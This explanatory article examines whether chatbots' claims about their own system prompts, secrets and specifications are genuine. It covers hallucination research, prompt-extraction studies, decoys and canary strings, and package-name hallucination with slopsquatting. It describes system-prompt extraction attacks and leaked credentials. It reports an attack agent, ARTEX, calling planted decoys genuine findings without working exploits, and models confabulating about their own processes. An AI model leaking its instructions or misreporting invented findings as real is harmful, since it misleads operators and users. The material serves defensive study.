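# How to tell whether a language model's disclosures about itself are real or invented

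## What a language model can and cannot know about itself

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes after the text it already has. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People often ask a chatbot about itself: what its hidden instructions are, how large it is, what machine it runs on, what passwords it holds. The reply may be copied from real text in the model's input, recalled from training, invented, or taken from false text that an operator planted to mislead snoopers. A disclosure is any text that a model presents as information about its own instructions, design, surroundings or secrets, whatever its origin. A confabulation is a disclosure that the model composed only because it was plausible. Researchers use the broader word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods on any subject.

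A disclosure can be reliably true only if the model got the fact from somewhere. Because of how a model writes, there are two possible sources.

### How a model writes

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one splits into several: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. To write a reply, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually among the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

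p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model's context is the text it takes in at each round. It includes the user's messages, the reply so far, any documents or search results the software has inserted, and usually a system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator (the company or person running the service) places before the user's messages. Users usually can't see it.

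The weights are the numbers a model uses to turn a context into probabilities. The developer sets them in two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which runs up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. In post-training, the developer further adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions and answers questions, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. The weights then normally stay the same while people use the model.

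Nothing else enters the calculation except the random draw that picks each token. The model has no separate channel for inspecting itself. A model with a trillion weights multiplies by them in every round, but no step counts them and writes the total into the context. A model can even lack access to the spelling of its own name. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

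### Facts in the context

An AI agent is a model that works through a job by running commands and using other tools. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, prints the instructions the firm gives to agents in a test of office work. The system prompt allows up to 500 steps and names two tools for ending the job. A second message describes the machine as an isolated Linux container with no internet connection, Python 3.13, and a 20-minute limit on any command. If an agent in that test is asked "How many steps may you take on this task?", it can answer truthfully by copying the number 500 from its context.

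The answer may still be false. Developers can train a model not to reveal its system prompt, so a model that has one may say it doesn't. (Such training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the prompt secret, according to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software-security nonprofit OWASP.) The model may also accurately repeat a prompt that is out of date. If the firm moved to a newer Python and forgot to update the prompt, the agent would still report the 3.13 in its instructions, even though its machine runs a later version. This agent could check by running a command that prints the version, and the output would become part of its context.

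### Facts that may be in the weights

Now suppose a user asks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon how much text it can take in at once, and nothing in the context gives the figure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the limit as one million tokens. To answer truthfully from its weights, the model must have been trained on text containing that figure and learned it well enough to reproduce it. The figure must also be for this version, not an earlier Gemini.

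A developer collects pretraining text before the model exists, so most of the text's information about AI models concerns older ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Its pretraining text could not have included its launch announcement. A model therefore has to get its name and maker from post-training, where the developer can write them in, or from the system prompt. Some models name the wrong maker.

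A model is also more likely to be right about a fact that appears often in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training data mentions capitals so often. Models are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appeared only once, in an obituary. A specification that appears only in a single technical document is closer to the birthday.

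### Facts in neither place

In a well-run service, the model does not know the key used to log in to the customer database. OWASP advises operators to keep credentials out of the system prompt and in systems that the model does not directly access. Under that arrangement, the model requests a customer's record, and other software attaches the key and fetches the record, so the key never enters the model's context. If a user asks for the key, the truthful answer is that the model does not know it. Any specific string the model offers is invented, even if it looks like a real key.

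Some operators put credentials in the system prompt despite advice not to. OWASP's first attack scenario is a system prompt that contains the credentials for a tool. A model with such a prompt can disclose real credentials when asked, but an outsider who sees only the reply can't tell whether the prompt contained any. Likewise, a model normally has server addresses only if somebody wrote them into its context or a tool returned them.

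A parameter count (the number of weights) can change groups. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Elon Musk revealed in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. Grok 4 was already in use by then, so a copy that had finished training earlier could give the right number only if xAI had put it in the training data or the system prompt, or if a web search had brought it into the context. Google did not publish Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count, so a user who got a number from that model had no public figure to check it against.

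### Why a model answers anyway

A model often fails to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, even if the user invites it to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, which Kalai and colleagues analyse by turning writing into a sorting problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors of the same form. Use the model's own probabilities to sort them, accepting every statement that the model rates above a set threshold. The rate at which the model produces errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it missorts:

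error rate ≥ 2 × missorting rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. Spelling has patterns, so a model sorts good spelling from bad almost perfectly and seldom misspells. But a person's name gives no hint of their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The paper derives a rule for arbitrary facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

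A secret key is even harder to guess than a birthday. A key of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and although the model has learned what keys look like, nothing in its training data points to the right one. The theorem covers facts of the kind found in the training text, so applying it to an operator's key is an inference, but the model is at least as poorly placed to guess the key as the birthday.

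The web has many examples of what a model's disclosures about itself might look like. OWASP's page alone links to several public collections of leaked system prompts, including ChatGPT's. Software manuals contain sample keys and server addresses, and every model launch brings articles with parameter counts and architecture details. A model trained on such text can invent a system prompt with the usual parts, such as a name, a date, a list of tools and a few prohibitions. Once a reply starts with a line like "Here are my instructions", the most likely continuation is a list of instructions, whether or not the context contains any.

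Post-training should remove the habit of guessing but only reduces it. Developers choose between models largely by their scores on standard tests, and most of those tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, so on average it scores higher than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses L points instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point one.

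Their experiment with Gemini 3 Pro shows the conflict. They had the model withhold its answer whenever two attempts at a factual question disagreed. Its share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score, with one point deducted for each error, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change.

Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models trained on those ratings learn to sound sure.

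Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a trivial system can avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums on a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". The second view seems more useful for questions about a model itself, because the model can always decline to answer, and declining is correct when it is asked for a key it never received.

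### How much current models guess

Models differ widely in how often they decline. The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the design. The model gets no documents and no tools, and its instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

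incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model failed to get right, rather than among all replies, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

The October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, give these rates for version 1.1 of the test:

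| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, got about 5% wrong, and declined or partially answered the remaining 37% or so. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score (correct minus incorrect answers per hundred questions) of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave over three times as many wrong answers.

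The habit can change quickly within one company's models. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the earlier version of the test, about a year before Argon's 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate, also on the earlier version, fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so figures from the two versions are not strictly comparable. But a fall from 88% to 4% is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

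The "incorrect" column can include near misses as well as wild inventions. The grading instructions count "1.5" as incorrect where the right software version is "1.5.0". They count a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names, one of them right.

The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, and each has a published answer. None are about the model answering them. Developers may also train a model specifically on how to talk about its name or its instructions, which could make it guess more or less often about those than about case law. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is a reason to be wary of its unsupported specific claims in general, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes up a system prompt or a key when asked for one.

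## What makes a disclosure genuine, and how evidence for it is weighed

To judge whether a page of text that a chatbot presents as its system prompt is real, a user has to consider where the text could have come from and how likely each possibility is. A hallucination rate can't settle the question because it describes thousands of answers together.

### Five origins

A disclosure can come about in five ways:

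- The model copies it from its context, as an agent does when it repeats the step limit in its instructions.
- The model recalls it from training, and it is about this model. Its own name is the usual example.
- The model recalls it from training, but it is about another model or an older version of this one.
- The model invents it because it is plausible.
- The operator plants it as a decoy, which is false text meant to mislead or expose anyone who extracts it. The model usually copies a decoy from its context exactly as it would copy a real instruction.

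Models may fairly often describe themselves with information they recall about another model. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models, and 11 named the wrong developer. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *STEMMA* (2026), a study of how consistently models identify themselves, raises the possibility that the new model picks up traces of the stronger model's identity. But a wrong name may also be a guess, and the count of 11 doesn't distinguish guesses from recall.

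An experimenter who controls both the training and the context can test whether a model is copying from its context or recalling its training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model is trained on screenshots that each show a reference code, and learns to type that code into a search field. In the test, a different code appears in the same place. The model types the new code if it is reading the screenshot and the old one if it is relying on memory. An operator can similarly change a line of the system prompt and check whether the disclosure changes with it.

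A model can recall a false statement whose only source is its own earlier output. Many developers now have models reason at length during training and reward the whole text whenever the final answer is correct, which also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected such statements from six open models and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. After this training, the models chose their own false statement more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The material was trivia and reading comprehension, so the result doesn't show that models memorise invented system prompts. A disclosure recalled in this way would still be an invention, because it doesn't come from a real document.

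One answer can also mix real and invented details. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a test in which one reply contained the real code from the system prompt next to an invented token and an invented login. A longer disclosure might open with a name and date from the context, continue with rules recalled from an older version, and end with invented rules in the same style. Proof that one line is real therefore doesn't show that the others are.

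### Four questions within "genuine"

Courts have long had to decide whether documents are genuine. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it "is what the proponent claims it is". *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) shows that the evidence needed depends heavily on the claim. In *People v. Walker*, a California murder case under a similar state rule, police found photos of handguns on the defendant's phone. The defence objected that nobody had shown that the guns were real or that any of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court accepted the pictures as "gun photos found on defendant's phone", because the prosecution had claimed nothing more. According to Johnson, most courts are stricter and ask for proof of every fact that makes the item relevant.

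A model's disclosure likewise comes with a claim about what it is. "This text is in my context" is a smaller claim than "these are the instructions the company wrote for this product", and the same text can satisfy one and fail the other. Calling a disclosure genuine involves four questions:

- Does a real source exist, and did the text come from it?
- Is the wording faithful to the source?
- Is the source current?
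- Is the source what the model says it is?

The question about wording is the easiest to turn into a number. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, use two measures. An exact match requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear in the extracted text. An approximate match requires

length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the real prompt ≥ 90%

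Both lengths are in tokens, and the longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens appearing in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both measures track how much of the prompt the reply contains, and neither lowers the score for additions. So a reply containing the full prompt followed by a page of invented rules would count as an exact match.

An accurate paraphrase comes from a real source but doesn't reproduce its exact wording. Zheng and colleagues compared a model's description of the instructions for one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with text that others had recovered from the program's files. The wording differed, but the two texts scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The description is good evidence of the meaning of the instructions but poor evidence of any exact phrase or figure in them, because changing one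 number would barely change a score computed over the whole text.

A model may recite an outdated prompt word for word. The text is then genuine as a historical document, but it is false for the model to call it "my instructions". Dating the text can be hard even when the operator has published an original. Zhang and colleagues compared text extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with a published prompt dated 4 March 2024. The extracted text lacked three of the published sentences, including one about stereotyping, and had an extra one about being unable to open links. Extractions in several languages were consistent, so the researchers consider it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. The extracted text also gave the date as 13 March 2024. According to the prompt, the model's knowledge ended seven months earlier, so at least the date probably came from the context.

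A model's self-report can be true without being genuine, because the model may have guessed correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes the accuracy of a self-report from its grounding. A report is grounded if different facts would have led to a different report. A model that says "my instructions tell me to be polite" out of habit will often be right, but it would say the same thing if its instructions didn't mention politeness. Its correct answer therefore gives the user no reason to believe what it says next about its instructions.

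Researchers disagree about whether a model introspects when it infers a fact about itself from its own replies. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. At a low setting, the model correctly answered "low" and pointed to its consistent, focused replies. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting shaped the replies and the replies led to the answer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone could draw the same conclusion by the same method. The objection matters more for verification, because such a disclosure gives users nothing they couldn't have worked out from the replies themselves. The example is also weak evidence that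 the model inferred anything, since a model that always answered "low" would have been right at the low setting too, and at a high setting this model denied having a temperature.

A model can also disclose a real document but mislabel it. Claude would do this if it presented its "soul document", which Anthropic used to train the model's character, as its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had confirmed the document is real.

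Decoys are also mislabeled, and often nothing else is wrong with them. A model may perfectly copy a false password from a real, up-to-date file, but the password doesn't unlock anything. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent called ARTEX attacked systems that contained decoys. In 30 of 110 valid runs, ARTEX reported a planted value as a genuine finding, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working attack to support the report.

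### The odds calculation

A user who can't see the original has to work with probabilities. The standard tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form, which *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out for judges and juries:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the chance that the disclosure is genuine divided by the chance that it isn't, before the new evidence. The posterior odds are the same thing afterwards. The likelihood ratio is

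probability of the evidence if the disclosure is genuine ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not

Here is an example with hypothetical numbers. A shop's chatbot prints what it presents as its system prompt. The user thinks that one in five such texts is genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The user asks again in a new conversation and gets the same text. Suppose this happens 90% of the time with real text and 40% of the time with invented text, since models do repeat their inventions, including the names of software packages that don't exist. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25, and the posterior odds are 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The text is still more likely to be invented than real.

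The result depends heavily on the prior probability that the disclosure is real. With even prior odds, the same agreement would raise the probability from 50% to 69%. A well-run service never shows the model a database password, so if the disclosure were one, the prior might be one in a thousand, and agreement would raise it to about 0.2%.

The 40% is the chance of seeing agreement if the text is invented. The chance that the text is invented, given agreement, is 64% in the example. People often confuse the two, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The user also can't ask ten more times and multiply by 2.25 each time, because the rule allows simple multiplication only for independent evidence. Repeated answers from the same model aren't independent, since a model whose most probable answer is an invention will keep producing it.

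A secret random string is far stronger evidence. Suppose the operator has put 16 random letters and digits into the system prompt and told nobody. Such a string is a canary string: if it turns up in an output, it shows where the text came from. With upper-case and lower-case letters there are 62¹⁶ possible strings, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸. Even if a genuine disclosure would include the string only half the time, the likelihood ratio is

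0.5 ÷ (1 ÷ 4.8 × 10²⁸) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁸

Prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of about 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.

No real test is quite that certain, because the calculation leaves out ordinary mistakes. The string might have reached the model through a document in the same conversation, or through logs that ended up in its training data. If the chance of such a leak is one in a million, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 500,000, which is still over 200,000 times the ratio for agreement. The match is also evidence only for the string, so the text around it needs its own evidence.

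The 90% and 40% would have to come from tests on models whose prompts the tester knows. An operator, who has the prompt, can estimate a ratio for each reply. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) built a filter that does this in *PromptKeeper*. They generated many replies with the system prompt and many without it, then calculated the average log-probability of each reply's tokens, which measures how predictable the text is given the prompt. The filter calculates the same average for each new reply and compares how common that value is among replies written with the prompt and among those written without it. In most of their experiments, they set the filter to miss about 5% of leaks.

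An outsider doesn't have the prompt and usually doesn't have the model's probabilities, so their likelihood ratio is a personal estimate. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that Bayesian theory doesn't support jurors using an expert's ratio in Bayes' formula, because the theory covers only a person's own decisions. Someone who publishes a disclosure would do better to publish the full replies and the results of any comparison tests, so that readers can make their own estimates.

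### Why plausibility is weak evidence

Users tend to notice detail, confidence and formatting first. These features are worth even less than agreement, because invented text usually has them too. The numbers in this table are again invented:

| Feature | Probability if genuine | Probability if invented | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many specific details | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |
| Confident tone | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
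| Official formatting | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |
| The model confirms it when asked | 90% | 75% | 1.20 |

If the four features were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 1.6, raising a probability of 20% to 29%. They tend to occur together, so the true effect is probably smaller.

A language model can produce invented details as easily as real ones. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The model described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and added that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. A detail is strong evidence only if it is hard to guess and the user can check it against something. A canary string meets both conditions, but an unfamiliar project name in a supposed system prompt may meet neither.

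False answers often sound confident. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) describe hallucinations as responses that "sound confident but are actually incorrect or even nonsensical".

Official formatting is easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues point out that models can write prompts about as well as people can, and PromptKeeper uses this ability. When its filter detects a leak, it discards the reply and generates another from a dummy prompt. Jiang and colleagues have the model draft the dummy prompt, and then adjust its length to match the real one. A user who asks for the instructions may therefore get a tidy, believable page that contains none of the operator's instructions.

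A model's assurance that a disclosure is real has a similar weakness. When a user asks "Is that really your system prompt?", the model produces its answer by the same process as the disclosure, which is now part of its context. Training can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal found that after training with the reward, models were on average 7.23% less likely to decline to answer questions about their own false statements.

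Lindsey's experiments show that a correct self-report is little evidence for the claims that accompany it. Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a known concept into the internal activity of Claude models, and so knew what a true report would be. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. But even the correct reports included extra description that Lindsey could not verify, such as a remark that the inserted thought was "overly intense". Similarly, ARTEX identified at least one item as a decoy or trap in 10 runs, but in 5 of those it still reported a different planted value as genuine.

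Implausible features can be more informative than plausible ones. In one run, ARTEX noticed that a web address returned the same secret for every request, even on a closed port, and concluded that it couldn't trust the result. A real service would rarely do that, so the likelihood ratio of real to fake was far below 1.

Security software vendors have run into the same problem. Acunetix, a commercial website scanner, warns that its alert for a leaked system prompt may be a false positive, because models sometimes generate text that resembles a system prompt but doesn't reflect the real configuration. Invicti's *LLM System Prompt Leakage* gives a similar warning and recommends manual verification. A site's owner can compare the flagged text with the real prompt. An outsider who only rereads the flagged text can judge only whether it is plausible.

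## Invented package names

Anyone can look up whether a software package exists, but outsiders usually can't look up a chatbot's real system prompt. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own. Python programmers get most of theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use a similar one called npm. The command "pip install" followed by a name downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist, which researchers call a package hallucination. The model generates such a name token by token, just as it generates an invented line of a system prompt. Researchers can therefore use package names to study invented text, checking each name against the registry.

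### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large count of invented package names and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave coding tasks to 16 models, which produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the replies. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024.

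The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct invented names. Commercial models invented names 5.2% of the time on average, and open models 21.7%. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B, a small model from Meta.

Few of the names were misspellings of real ones. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were within two character changes of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six changes away. Some may have been JavaScript names given as Python ones, since 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages, but npm holds millions of names and an invented one could match by chance. Such a mix-up would resemble a model describing itself with facts about another model. Outdated knowledge explained very few of the names. The researchers found 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI,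 and the models named only 133 of them.

Newer commercial models do about as well as the best of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models that came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 replies. The November 2026 version of the paper, which replaces the numbers in three earlier versions, gives these rates:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented name |
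|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per reply, because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named across four programming languages.

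### Repetition and agreement

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented package names recur by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% where it came back all ten times. It never came back in 39%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly repetition suggests that a package exists. If a real package's name always came back all ten times, that result would be 1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3 times as likely for a real name as for an invented one. The ratio is lower if real names sometimes drop out. For a package with a 20% prior probability of existing, ten matching answers would raise that probability to only 37%. A name that never comes back is more suspicious, but we can't tell how much more, because the experiment did not include a similar test of real names.

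The temperature setting may explain part of the repetition. In their main experiment, the researchers asked for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model almost always picks its most likely token. If they kept that setting for the reruns, some names came back because the output could vary little. Someone repeating a question to a chatbot often doesn't know its temperature either.

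Models can often tell whether a package name they produced is real. The researchers showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output, while CodeLlama accepted most names as valid. But letting DeepSeek 6.7B reject its own names and try again up to five times lowered its rate of invented names only from 16.14% to 13.04%. The test also depends on the model having seen many real package names in training. A model usually hasn't seen an operator's private system prompt in training, so its judgment of whether a supposed prompt is real deserves less trust.

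Agreement between different models is better evidence than repetition by one, but it isn't proof. In the 2024 experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output, so comparing models would catch most inventions but miss the most common ones. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. They are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct inventions, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model named a nonexistent package, or 42%. Each model produced each of these names at least once in about 40,000 replies, though not necessarily in answer to the same prompt.

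Models can agree on a falsehood because they learned from similar text. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that every model developer trains on those tutorials. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Four of the shared names begin with "@ember/", a prefix for parts of the Ember web framework that programmers can use in code but can't install separately. Some pairs of models share especially many invented names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had 344 in common, out of the 1,005 that at least one of them invented. Every model can therefore give the same name every time even though no such package exists, and the same could happen with a supposed hidden prompt.

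### How to check a name

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists from 2025. Packages that appeared after those lists but before the experiment therefore counted as inventions. For the November version, Churilov looked up the names in the live registries. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect names from the install commands and import statements in the replies. Discard file paths, placeholders, names that the registry would reject, and the import names of real packages.
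2. Look up each remaining name in two ways. PyPI has two public lookup services, and for npm the two sources are the registry itself and a separate database called deps.dev.
3. Record "exists" if the service returns the package and "absent" if it returns the standard "not found" code, 404. Record "unknown" for anything else, such as a timeout or a server error.
4. Repeat both lookups at least 12 hours later. Call a name absent only if both methods gave that result both times. If the methods disagree, call it unknown.
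5. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the time when the model named it. If the package came first, the name was not an invention. If the model came first, the name was an invention that somebody has since registered.

The second method guards against a fault in one service, and the 12-hour gap guards against a temporary outage. The "unknown" verdict keeps a failed connection from counting as evidence that a package doesn't exist. The dates matter because Churilov collected the replies in April 2026 and checked the registries in November. Some replies came from batch jobs for which only the start and end times were available, so Churilov also called a name unknown if the package appeared between those times.

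Churilov ran the two rounds on 7 and 8 November, sending 14,821 requests with no server errors. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 2,257 were absent, 25 had appeared since the model named them, 161 had existed beforehand, and 21 were unknown. Churilov had written down the definitions and the main statistical test before the first lookup, and logged 20 later changes with reasons. Readers cannot check the timing, because the time stamps come from a private repository.

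The procedure also corrected the number of shared inventions. Earlier versions reported 127 names that all five models had invented, 109 for PyPI and 18 for npm. The stored data actually contained 121 for PyPI, which made 139 in all. Churilov removed 35 of them:

| | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names in the stored data | 121 | 18 |
| Valid import names | −26 | 0 |
| Package already existed | −3 | −2 |
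| Extraction error | −1 | 0 |
| Unknown | −3 | 0 |
| Remaining | 88 | 16 |

The 26 valid import names came from correct code. A Python package can have one name on PyPI and another inside a program. For example, a programmer installs "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2" to use it. Someone who searches PyPI for "cv2" may wrongly conclude that the model invented a package. Churilov removed a name for this reason only if it never appeared in an install command, because "pip install cv2" would be a real mistake.

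Import names had also inflated the rates. Churilov's correction reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions removed were import names. Some import names are probably still miscounted, since the conversion table covers only about 1,157 common ones. A failed lookup is evidence of invention only if the checker has correctly interpreted the model's claim.

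### Why an existing package may still be an invention

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, so an invented name can become a real package. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. Models kept recommending the command "pip install huggingface-cli", although the correct package name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. A lookup after he published it would find the package, even though models had been naming it before it existed. Invented web addresses can become real in the same way.

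An attacker can do the same with malicious code and wait for people to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025, as Nesbitt recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). The two had been discussing how a registry's records of failed lookups could show which nonexistent packages people were trying to install, and so which names were most valuable to an attacker.

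Churilov's figures suggest that people register few of the invented names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had become packages. One had carried malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so they may include attacks, ordinary projects that happen to share the name, and names that researchers registered to keep attackers from using them.

Churilov could also test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, because the list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. One of the 104 shared names became a package, about the same proportion as among the unpublished names (24 of 2,178). The main comparison, between groups of similarly common names, excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, but it rests on only two registrations, both of unpublished names.

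At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. Ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and a lookup finds nothing. The other 13 were on npm, which put placeholders under those names to stop anyone from reusing them. A simple lookup would report that these 13 packages exist, although there is nothing useful to install. The lookup also doesn't show where the model got the name. The model may have learned it from text about the malicious package, or it may have made up the same plausible name that the attacker chose.

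Comparing dates doesn't fully solve the problem. An attacker might register a name that an older model invented, and a newer model might then invent the same name. The package would be older than the newer model's reply, so Churilov's procedure would treat the name as real. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may already have contained such packages, so their rates are lower bounds.

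*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, August 2026) gives a much higher figure for registered names. Raj and Sahu gave 300 coding prompts to a small Llama model and passed the tasks it failed to a larger one. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinated, and 90 of those packages were already on PyPI. They conclude that about half of the packages small models invent already exist as squatted names or poor imitations.

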